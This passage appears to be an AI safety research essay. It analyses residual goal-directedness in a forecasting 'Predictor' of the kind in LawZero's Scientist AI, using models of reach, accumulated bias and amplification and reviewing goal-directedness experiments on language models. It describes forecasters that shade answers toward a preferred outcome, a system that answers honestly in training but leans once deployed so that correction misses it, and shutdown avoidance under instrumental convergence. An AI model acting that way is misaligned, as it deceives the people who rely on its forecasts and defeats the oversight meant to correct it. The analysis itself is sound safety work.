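With λ = 0.001, a system that loses 0.01 in accuracy by departing from its honest forecast gains overall only if the departure increases the outcome by more than 10 units. On the log score, a system loses about 0.01 nats by forecasting 57% when its honest forecast is 50%. If each unit is one bank failure, the system would exaggerate by seven percentage points only when doing so caused more than ten extra failures.

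A threshold at this break-even point is attractive because it explains how a system could have a real preference and still answer honestly. It also suggests that if training has failed to remove a preference, developers could penalize inaccuracy more heavily or limit the effect any single answer can have.

But a system can also exaggerate by less than seven points, and an exaggeration one-tenth as large incurs only about one-hundredth of the log-score penalty. Suppose the seven-point exaggeration would cause only five extra failures. The system values these at 0.005, which is half the penalty, so exaggerating that much is a net loss. If failures rise in proportion to the exaggeration, a 0.7-point exaggeration causes half a failure, which the system values at 0.0005, and the penalty is only 0.0001. The system therefore gains from exaggerating slightly, and it does best at about 1.8 points.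 The break-even condition thus rules out large exaggerations but not small ones. Whether the small ones matter depends on the system's reach, meaning how far its outputs can move outcomes in the world.

Rounding the answers prevents small departures from honesty on most questions, but it adds near-ties at the boundaries between allowed answers. Suppose the system may only report multiples of 10%. If the honest probability is 50%, reporting 60% worsens the expected log score by 0.02 nats, so at λ = 0.001 the system has to gain more than 20 units of outcome to prefer that report. But if the honest probability is 55%, the expected scores for reporting 50% and 60% differ by only 0.0001 nats, so a gain of about 0.14 units would be enough to change the report.

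λ is also hard to measure. MEG cannot be used for this because it does not depend on the scale of utility. The condition also assumes that a system makes every departure that brings it a net benefit, and no others. Real systems may be less consistent, missing some of these departures or making others that gain them nothing.

### Where goals explain more than mechanisms

A developer who cannot measure λ might instead treat a system as too goal-directed once a description of its goals predicts its behaviour better than a description of its mechanism does. This test is sensible because people worry that a goal would lead a system to deceive them or resist shutdown in situations where a list of its past reactions gives no warning. Orseau and colleagues' method is already close to this test, since it compares the two kinds of description directly.

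A threshold based on whether a system is easier to predict from its goals than from its mechanism would have little to do with danger, because far too many harmless things would fail it. A mouse that goes to the cheese is easier to predict from its liking for cheese than from its nerve cells. Bacteria meet Dung's similar criterion, and a thermostat is a borderline case.

The test would also pass some systems that deserve attention, such as the tumour classifier with a weight of 1.01. If we assume that the classifier reports the honest probability, we can predict its report of 10.09% to within a tenth of a percentage point, and adding a preference for tumours improves the prediction very slightly. A Predictor with the same bias would look like a mechanism by any practical standard, even if it influenced millions of decisions.

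The result also depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues' probability does. AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that Dennett's approach works only when people already know which goals to expect. They know this for familiar machines but may not for a neural network with a trillion parameters.

A threshold based on whether some utility function fits a system's behaviour, rather than whether it predicts that behaviour, would be worse. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a mouse that always turns left maximises the function that gives 1 to a life of left turns and 0 to everything else. Every system would therefore be over the threshold, including those that nobody would call goal-directed.

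### Large goals and long horizons

Ngo's own account puts the danger much further up the scale. Self-preservation and resources are useful subgoals, but only for an agent whose goals are large enough to benefit from them and which pursues them even when this leads to extreme outcomes. He calls this combination goal-directed agency and breaks it down into six traits:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
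- planning, which includes considering long sequences of actions;
- consequentialism, or choosing plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence, or working as a whole towards the plan it judges best;
- flexibility in changing the plan when circumstances change.

Each trait is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. The satnav in Ngo's example is slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around traffic, while a calculator probably has none of the traits. A question-answering system could be very intelligent and still lack planning or consequentialism.

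The scale of its goals best separates a dangerous machine from a mouse. Ngo notes that ordering ten coffees might raise someone's chance of getting one by a percentage point, but people rarely consider this, even when they can afford it, because their goal is "get a coffee" and not "maximise the probability of having a coffee". Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point about time. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. A threshold that ruled out large, long-term goals would thus permit many useful systems and forbid those with a reason to seek power.

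This is the most plausible of the four positions as an account of AI takeover, but Ngo offers his six traits as a starting point for analysis and sets no cut-off for any of them. A developer would have to choose six cut-offs or find a way to combine the traits into one score.

The scale of a system's goals can also grow after training. Ngo expects developers to train systems on tasks much smaller and shorter than those the systems will eventually perform, and he thinks the goals learned in training may extend to larger settings. People evolved in small groups, yet some now try to influence the whole world or the distant future. A system that passed a test of the scale of its goals in the laboratory might therefore fail the same test in use.

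Many small goals can also have a large joint effect. By Ngo's account, humanity took over the world without a centuries-long plan, because many individuals each tried to extend their own influence a little. A Predictor that leans toward certain outcomes only in the next day's news has a short horizon, but if it advised a government every morning, the effects could still accumulate over years.

A goal's scale is also separate from its strength. A system could care about the state of the world in 2100 with a goal weight λ of only 0.001. That goal would be large by Ngo's criteria but weak by a test of λ. The break-even condition suggests that such goals deserve particular suspicion, because the system could gain much more than 10 units over a century.

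### The case that weak goals are harmless

Grace's 2022 essay gives the fullest argument that a little goal-directedness is not dangerous. She distinguishes a true utility maximiser, which takes every effective opportunity to bring about its preferred outcome, from a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards an outcome in some circumstances but not consistently. Every physical system is a pseudo-agent at best, because true maximisation would take too much computation.

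She describes a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A better thermostat also controls the windows. A system much further along upgrades the house, buys research, influences the owner's culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Humans are perhaps not very far along this spectrum, though she finds them close enough to utility maximisers to be alarming.

Grace thinks there may be many useful systems, which she calls weak pseudo-agents, near the thermostat's end of the spectrum. One could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", arranged to make a tidy house much more likely. It would not search for strange new ways to tidy or tend to become more consistent. She expects the market to favour moderate goal-directedness, because buyers have a reason to avoid extreme maximisers if such systems cause trouble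 whenever their goals are slightly wrong. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Katja Grace concludes that there is an empirical answer to how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster, somewhere between a rock and a utility maximiser, and that arguments about risk are incomplete without it. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work already addresses her objections or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them. A revised argument would still need to specify how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster, or explain why it doesn't have to.

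The same gap weakens Grace's case as a defence of any particular threshold. She presents her list as holes in an argument that AI is dangerous, some of which others may have filled, and such holes are not evidence of safety. Her examples are also machines that tidy houses or run social media accounts, whereas the Scientist AI's guardrail would help decide which actions of other, possibly dangerous, systems go ahead. A weak, reflex-like bias in those decisions could let harm through, because the other systems would do the planning.

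### Whether weak goals stay weak

A threshold above zero would offer little protection if systems below it tended to become more goal-directed. Coherence arguments give one reason to expect this. They show that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. It seems to follow that a capable agent would correct its inconsistencies and become a utility maximiser, which would make it more goal-directed.

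Shah's observation about left-turning mice responds to this argument. Since every behaviour maximises some utility function, an agent can be perfectly coherent without being goal-directed in any worrying sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of a utility function that rates the agent's actual history above every other history. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Shah has since granted that expected utility maximisation constrains a system if one specifies what it would do in every possible situation. He maintains that coherence arguments alone, without assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely, do not imply that AI is dangerous.

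Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence arguments may still discourage behaviour that they permit. She thinks they describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and her 2022 essay adds that nobody knows how strong this pressure is or whether it reliably leads anywhere. She imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

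The pressure to become more agentic should be weak for a Predictor once training is over. Ngo argues that this pressure arises in systems that can modify themselves. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues specify keeps no memory between queries, so it could not gradually make its preferences more consistent while in use. Training does remove inconsistencies, but among its probabilities rather than its preferences. Ngo also argues that agency is a set of abilities that will not arise unless training selects for them, which, if true, would help LawZero's case. These arguments do not cover a larger system that stores the Predictor's answers and acts on them, or a later Predictor that LawZero trains on data the first one has influenced.

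### One number or several

Rearranging the break-even condition shows why no single limit on λ works for every use. The highest goal weight at which a given departure brings no net gain is the accuracy lost divided by the outcome gained. The following figures are invented and use one bank failure as the unit.

| Use of the forecast | Accuracy lost | Outcome gained | Highest λ at which the departure does not pay |
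|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on it | 0.01 | 0 | No limit |
| It concerns one bank, whose depositors react | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| It concerns 1,000 banks, whose depositors all react | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| Two forecasts tie and the system chooses | 0 | Anything above 0 | 0 |

The goal can be the same in every row, but the rows differ in how far the forecast can move the outcome and in whether the people who deploy the system have left it any ties to break. Capability matters too, because a system that does not realise its forecast can cause a bank run cannot use that fact. A more capable system may find departures with larger gains, or ties that its designers had not noticed.

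A developer could still publish one number by fixing these conditions in advance. The number would be a ceiling on λ for a named system, with a stated limit on what its answers can change and outside code that breaks ties. It would lapse if any of these changed. To be useful, it would have to be based on the worst case those conditions allow, and small departures would need a separate limit because the break-even condition does not exclude them. Even then, λ measures only the strength of a goal. Ngo's traits and Grace's spectrum both suggest that goal-directedness has several dimensions, and Grace says that a tendency to make oneself more coherent may be quite different from having consistent preferences.

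## How greater capability can enlarge the effect of a weak goal

A weak preference may have a larger effect as a system becomes more capable, even if the preference itself does not change. People rely more on accurate answers, so each answer has more influence. They also ask more questions, and small biases in the answers may add up. The system may find better ways to bring about the outcome it prefers, and its answers may shape later systems.

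### Wider reach

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how reach matters when a forecast affects what it predicts. In the model, a forecaster weighs accuracy against a preferred outcome each time it answers.

Suppose that the honest probability of an event is p and the forecaster reports p + δ, where δ is its lean. A quadratic score charges the squared difference between the report and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On average the leaning report costs exactly δ² more than the honest one. The forecaster also prefers more of some outcome, such as bank failures, and its reach s is the amount of that outcome that one unit of lean produces. With goal weight λ, the net benefit of leaning is

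λsδ − δ².

This is largest at δ = λs/2, which moves the outcome by sδ = λs²/2. The results for λ = 0.001 are as follows.

| Reach s | Lean δ | Accuracy lost | Outcome moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 5 |

The effect grows with the square of reach, because greater reach makes each unit of lean more effective and also makes a larger lean worth the lost accuracy. The goal weight is the same in every row, yet the effect at a reach of 100 is 10,000 times the effect at a reach of 1. A developer who tested the forecaster at a reach of 1 could have detected the goal only by noticing a report of 50.05% instead of 50%.

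If the honest probability is 50%, the effect grows with the square of reach only until reach is 1,000. At that point the lean is at its maximum of 0.5, and the effect then grows in proportion to reach. The choice of score matters less. Near 50%, the log score penalizes a small lean about twice as heavily, which halves the lean and the effect, but the effect still grows with the square of reach until the lean reaches its maximum.

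The assumption that the forecaster makes a fresh trade-off with each answer matters more. The forecaster's lean might instead be a fixed error left over from training. A fixed lean of 0.0005 moves the outcome by 0.05 at a reach of 100, which is a hundredth of what the trade-off produces. A developer could test for this difference by asking the same question while varying how many people will supposedly act on the answer, and checking whether the lean grows. The developer would need to know the honest answer for each audience, since a larger audience can change that answer too.

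A system that only predicts can make this trade-off only if it can tell that its answers have influence. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to phrase questions so that the answers have none, by asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the answer is deleted at once. Under that assumption s is zero, and so is the best lean. But the people who asked will read the answer anyway, and a system whose preference concerns the actual world could take that into account. The assumption can also contradict what the system knows from its data. The conditional probability is then undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective, so a preference can determine which answer the system gives. Bengio and colleagues recognise this second problem and suggest that another instance of the system check whether releasing the answer would do harm.

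### Accumulation over many answers

A slight preference can also matter when no single answer has much influence. Suppose a system makes 10,000 independent choices between two options and picks its preferred option 51% of the time. It will pick that option about 5,100 times, with a standard deviation of about 50. A majority requires just over 5,000, which is about two standard deviations lower, so the preferred option gets a majority about 97.7% of the time.

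Each of these choices carries only 0.0002 nats of evidence for the preference on the MEG score, but all 10,000 together carry 2 nats, enough to shift even odds to about 7 to 1. If the expected majority is z standard deviations away from a tie, the choices carry about z²/2 nats in total, however small the lean. A lean one-tenth as strong needs a hundred times as many choices to become equally reliable, and together those choices also carry 2 nats. An observer who sees every choice and knows which side the lean might favor therefore has only modest evidence even when the result is nearly certain. An observer who samples one choice in ten has only 0.2 nats.

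Reviewing the running total does not help much. After 1,000 choices the preferred side should be ahead by 20, but chance alone typically puts one side ahead by about 32.

All this assumes that the leans point the same way. Over 10,000 choices, leans that agree put the preferred side ahead by 200 on average. If each lean points in a random direction, most of them cancel and the average lead is typically about 2, far below the chance variation of about 100. If 55% of the leans favour one side and 45% the other, the first side is ahead by 20 on average and wins the majority about 58% of the time.

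For a predictor, then, we need to check what could bias its answers in the same direction. LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. But the same weights answer every query, so a preference stored in them would still bias all the answers in the same way. An error unrelated to any preference could do the same. For example, a network that rounded all small probabilities down would underestimate every rare harm, and a guardrail built on it would be too permissive about all of them. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so the argument depends on such shared biases being rare.

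The choices must also affect the same outcome, and the drift must go uncorrected along the way. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the individual releases, or keeping a running account of it. The allowance for each release would have to be very small. To keep the expected drift over 10,000 choices to 20, the lean on each choice could be at most a tenth of a percentage point, and gathering three nats of evidence for a lean of that size would take about 1.5 million choices.

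### Better planning toward the same outcome

A more capable system may also get more of its preferred outcome for the same loss of accuracy. Suppose that all the departures from accurate prediction available to it reduce accuracy equally, and that their effects on the outcome follow a bell curve. The best of 10 departures should lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9, so the gain grows slowly as the search widens. It grows much faster if a few departures have effects thousands of times larger than the rest, because the gain then depends mainly on finding one of them.

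The best-known argument for amplification is Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same subgoals because these help with very different final goals. *The Veto Variable* gives his list as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. If he is right, a modest goal could lead to the same behaviour as an ambitious one.

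Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes, which consist of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a value, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is roughly the average reward, over many reward functions, that an optimal agent could go on to collect from there. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one and gets 2/3 on average, the mean of the larger of two draws.

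Their results apply when one action can lead to a copy of every state that another action can lead to, plus at least one more. Swapping the values of the matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set, so most reward functions favour the larger set. Shutdown typically leaves an agent with a single state. If an agent could end up either shut down or in any of nine other states, and each state's reward were drawn independently from the same distribution, avoiding shutdown would be optimal for 90% of reward functions.

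Turner and colleagues prove this for optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, though an appendix relaxes the assumption of optimality. They leave it to later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. The assumption of optimality removes the difference between weak and strong goals, because multiplying every reward by 0.001 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An optimal agent with no other objective would avoid shutdown to gain a thousandth of a unit of reward as readily as to gain a thousand units.

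A Predictor with some residual goal-directedness also has accuracy as an objective. In the reach model, the best policy for both objectives together is a lean of λs/2, which is small whenever λs is small. Perfect optimisation would turn this lean into a bid for power only if an answer had enormous reach, or if answers were equally accurate and the preference alone decided between them.

Philosophers also dispute how much instrumental convergence predicts even for full agents. *The Veto Variable* reports Gallow's objection that randomly selected desires produce biases towards particular choices but no guarantees, and itself concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong form of the thesis, which neither the informal arguments nor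 theorems like those of Turner and colleagues establish. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but adds that it predicts little in the many situations where no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. It should predict more where an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. On that view, capability matters because it changes which options are open, and a system that only outputs probabilities is far from having such options unless the people or programs that use its answers have them.

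### Optimising an incomplete objective

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that planning ability tends to amplify a small misalignment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives the clearest proof of a similar claim. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot optimises an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another.

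Their example is a website where ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being matter equally, but the recommendation algorithm optimises only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the algorithm shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the others at zero.

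Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles, it has driven every unmentioned attribute to its minimum. The person can end up arbitrarily badly off if those attributes can fall far enough and if states that are very high on some attributes and very low on others are always bad. The proof assumes that the robot eventually gets as close as possible to the maximum of its objective. In the website example, a weaker optimiser might stop near 20 and do only good. The proof also assumes that the objective never changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who revises it at regular intervals can gain from the robot's work, at least in theory.

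Greater capability does not make every small error in a goal catastrophic. Leaving out an attribute is a large error, since it gives a weight of zero to something that should have full weight. Suppose instead that the algorithm optimises all four attributes but gives ad revenue a weight of 1.01 rather than 1. Full optimisation then gives a total of 19.9998 out of a possible 20. The loss is this small because the resource constraint uses squares, so each further increase in ad revenue takes more away from the other attributes. If the attributes traded off one for one, the extra 1% would be enough for the algorithm to put all the resources into ad revenue. The penalty δ² limits a leaning forecaster in the same way, but a tie between self-consistent forecasts removes that limit.

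The theory of amplification therefore applies to a Predictor only if the Predictor has the means to plan. An honest Predictor has one right answer to each well-posed question, and it has no memory to carry a long plan from one query to the next. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a hidden agent might infer its situation from clues in the question, and they advised against mentioning the AI itself in the question. They also argued that a secret plan would make a network's predictions less accurate by using computation needed for prediction. This argument is reasonable for a network that is short of computation, but a larger network has more to spare, so the same plan would reduce its accuracy less. When a user asks for a plan of action, planning is also part of the task. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous subgoals could return in that case, because selecting likely plans may resemble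 maximising a reward.

### Influence on later training and successors

The effects of a deployed answer can influence the next Predictor's training run, though not the run that produced the current one. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be added to a larger dataset for a future Predictor, where they count as ordinary records.

Suppose the old Predictor forecast a 90% chance that a bank would fail, and the forecast set off a run that made it fail. Contextualization marks the forecast in the new dataset as the old Predictor's output, but the dataset also records the failure, correctly, as a fact about the world. Unless the new Predictor infers that the forecast caused the run, it will rate similar banks as riskier than it otherwise would. This can happen even if the new Predictor has no lean of its own, because a lean is a departure from the honest estimate, and the recorded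 failure has raised the honest estimate itself.

Developers might also train a successor directly on its predecessor's answers. If every generation adds a lean of δ in the same direction and inherits a share f of the previous generation's total, the total approaches δ/(1 − f). This limit is about 1.1δ if the share is 10% and 10δ if it is 90%. The total grows without limit only if each generation inherits all of the previous generation's lean.

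Advice on how to build the successor could have a larger effect. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to help researchers design superintelligent systems more safely, and an answer that determines which of two designs they choose has very wide reach. In the reach model, a design that gives the successor ten times the goal weight also makes the successor's effect ten times as large. To influence the choice on purpose, the Predictor would have to have a preference about what happens after its own period of use, and it would have to predict how each design would turn out. A strong Predictor that favours bank failures might predict that a successor with the same preference would cause more of them, but a weak one could not.

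A Predictor that cannot modify itself could become more goal-directed only between generations, through the people who decide what to train next. Under consequence invariance, they must not select Predictors by the results of deployment, but ordinary commercial practice would break this rule, because a company that keeps whichever version its customers liked best is selecting for an effect on customers.

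### Whether training for accuracy shrinks the lean

Greater capability may also reduce the Predictor's lean toward a goal. Bengio and colleagues expect this because their training objective has a single best solution. According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, as the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, the deployed system becomes as safe as one that used the honest posterior. It is a separate assumption that this ideal system would be safe enough, and the designers have to check it for each use.

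If the average squared error relative to the honest posterior is e, the average lean can be at most √e. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 therefore lowers this ceiling by only a factor of 10. If reach grows a hundredfold over the same period, the largest possible effect still grows tenfold. To keep it constant, training would have to cut the error by a factor of 10,000. Whether accuracy improves enough to offset the growth in reach depends on how fast people extend that reach, which is largely their decision.

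A low average error can also hide a large lean that occurs rarely. A lean of 0.5 on one question in a million adds 0.00000025 to the average squared error, the same as a lean of 0.0005 on every question. Bengio and colleagues require that questions about the specified harm make up some minimum share of training, so that a lean on those questions adds more to the average error.

A model that converges on a single best solution is only as accurate as that solution. The tumour classifier with a weight of 1.01 also has a single best solution, and more computation brings it closer to reporting 10.09% rather than the true 10%. Any slight asymmetry in LawZero's objective would likewise remain after unlimited training.

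The reach model suggests that greater capability could also shield a weak goal from the training that is supposed to remove it. Nobody acts on the answers that a Predictor gives during training, so s is zero there and the best lean is zero. A forecaster that could tell training from use would therefore answer honestly throughout training, whatever its goal weight, and the accuracy objective would find nothing to correct. A less capable forecaster that could not tell them apart would lean in training as well, and training would correct the lean.

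This does not explain how such a goal would arise, since consequence-invariant training does not reward a system for having one. LawZero addresses that earlier step in its proof about training, where it tries to bound how often training produces a dangerous Predictor. If a goal does arise, accuracy training is a good remedy only if the goal biases answers to questions that come up often enough in training.

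### Product or minimum

Bengio and colleagues give no rule for combining the degrees of goal-directedness, capability and affordances into a degree of agency. They claim that removing one of these three pillars removes most of the danger. Multiplying the three fits that claim, and so does taking the smallest, because both rules give zero when any pillar is zero. The rules differ when goal-directedness is small but not zero, as these invented figures show.

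| System | Goal-directedness | Capability | Affordances | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A predictor with a weak goal | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same predictor with 100 times the capability | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The same predictor with 10 times the capability and affordances | 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

If agency is the product of the three pillars, greater capability can fully make up for a weak goal, so a limit on goal-directedness has to tighten as capability grows. If agency is instead the minimum of the three, a weak goal keeps it low however capable the system is, and one limit would work for systems of every size. But taking the minimum requires measuring all three pillars on a common scale, and no such scale exists.

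Each rule suits a different kind of machine. The minimum rule fits Grace's house-tidying robot, which is made of reflexes. A better model of the world doesn't change the reflex "if the body is in the hallway, move north", because the reflex doesn't use that model. The leaning forecaster does use its model of what its answers cause, and its effect grows faster with reach than a product would. The effect is λs²/2, so ten times the reach (s) makes up for a goal weight (λ) one-hundredth as large. Accumulating choices makes up for a weak goal more slowly, since a lean one-hundredth as strong needs 10,000 times as many choices to decide a majority as reliably.

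For the Scientist AI, the choice of rule depends on whether a leftover preference could use the Predictor's knowledge of consequences. The guardrail needs this knowledge, but LawZero's design is meant to keep it from influencing the Predictor's answers. If the design works, any remaining bias is a fixed error whose effect grows only as fast as its reach and the number of answers. Nobody has yet shown that it works, so the product rule is the safer assumption. Researchers could test this by training predictors of several sizes with the same small, known preference and measuring whether the bias grows with the size of the predictor and of the audience they describe to it.

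## What experiments on language models have found

Several recent experiments gave chat models and agents a task and measured how well, or how consistently, they carried it out. Most of the models had a goal in their instructions, so the results are better evidence of how strongly a model pursues an assigned goal than of whether it has a goal that nobody assigned. The results also illustrate how hard it is to distinguish a weak goal from low ability, or a slight tendency from random error.

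### How much of its ability a model uses

A language model may build a poor tower of blocks because it cannot measure the blocks accurately, or because it can but stops measuring too soon. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Everitt also co-wrote the paper that introduced MEG, which his team now groups with the measures that fail to separate goal-directedness from capability.

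Their score compares three average results on a task:

GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

The actual result is what the model gets, the random result is what it would get by choosing actions at random, and the achievable result is what it would get by making full use of its abilities. A model scores 1 if it uses its abilities fully, even if they are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

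Nobody can observe the achievable result directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks. Their tasks use a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has random noise of about 10% of the block's height. In the Information Gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. In a separate subtask, it only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. A simulation then draws a set of blocks, adds errors from that record to the true heights, and stacks the two blocks that look tallest. The average over 10,000 such draws is their estimate of the achievable result.

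With three blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest is 16.25 cm. Suppose a model's simulated towers average 16.1 cm and its actual towers average 15.6 cm. Its score is (15.6 − 15) / (16.1 − 15), or about 0.55. A model that measured so badly that its simulated towers averaged only 15.6 cm would score 1 for the same actual towers.

The other tasks work the same way but have more subtasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. The subtasks measure how many of the possible arrangements it can list (15 with five blocks), how accurately it adds up their heights, and how reliably it picks the best one. Plan and Execute also requires the model to build the towers move by move, while the environment randomly changes about a fifth of the model's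 moves and sometimes interrupts with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The Combined task also hides the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task could be due to chance. Models usually fell short because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built a suboptimal tower instead.

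Long conversations can also make language models perform worse, which might have explained the shortfall. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they handled the whole task alone, so length did not fully explain the shortfall.

The scores showed no clear relation to ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but they did no better than other models at Plan and Execute, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling and how many measurements they took when measuring was the only task. This suggests the score measures a fairly stable trait. Eight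 models in one toy environment are too few to show that the trait stays constant as capability grows, but they show that a model can gain an ability without using it in a larger task.

Instructions changed goal-directedness only somewhat. In Information Gathering, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, mostly when there were five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what it could achieve.

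The method assumes that models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks. If a model also stops early on the subtasks, the researchers will underestimate its abilities, which makes its goal-directedness score too high. They also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because those models often invented the environment's replies. Reasoning models are now standard, so the results describe an older generation of models.

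The main limitation of the score as a test for residual goal-directedness is that it covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops measuring for this reason gets a low score because it favours something else. A model with a low score could therefore still have a strong goal that the tester did not think of.

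### A look inside one agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and examined its internal state. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid, moving one square at a time, and could see the whole grid as text. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and ranged from open floors to mazes.

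The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids but 78.7% on the largest, and 100% of the time on open floors but 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was responding to the layout of the task, not to incidental features such as which corner held the goal.

An agent that makes a low share of optimal moves may still have a strong goal but a wrong idea of where the goal is, like the delivery drone with the faulty map. To test this, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to identify whether each square held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. The best probe was right about 70% of the time, and its maps were blurred. But even on the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true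 positions on average.

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on these decoded maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The true grid accounts for about 87% of the agent's moves, more than the decoded maps do. Some mistakes will also be optimal on a wrong map by luck, because at least one of the four moves is optimal on any map. In full mazes, where only one move is optimal at each square, 37.4% of the mistakes were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with the 25% expected if each map's best move were picked at random. The match improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent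 and the goal, but extra candidates also make more moves count as optimal.

Other probes were used to test whether the model's activations encoded a plan. After the model had reasoned about the grid, a probe could predict its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% by chance. Predictions of the first five moves were all correct at most 7.3% of the time. That is well above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance, but it suggests that the activations hold little more than the next few steps in a readable form.

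Both kinds of evidence broadly indicate that the agent moves towards the goal using a rough map. It is less certain whether the agent uses the map that the probes found. The researchers overwrote parts of the network's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The agent's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes read the map had no effect. So a probe can find information in a network without showing that the network acts on it.

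One set of tests came closer to showing residual goal-directedness. The agent was almost perfect at collecting keys and opening the doors that blocked its way. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, though nobody had asked it to collect keys. In these tests 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

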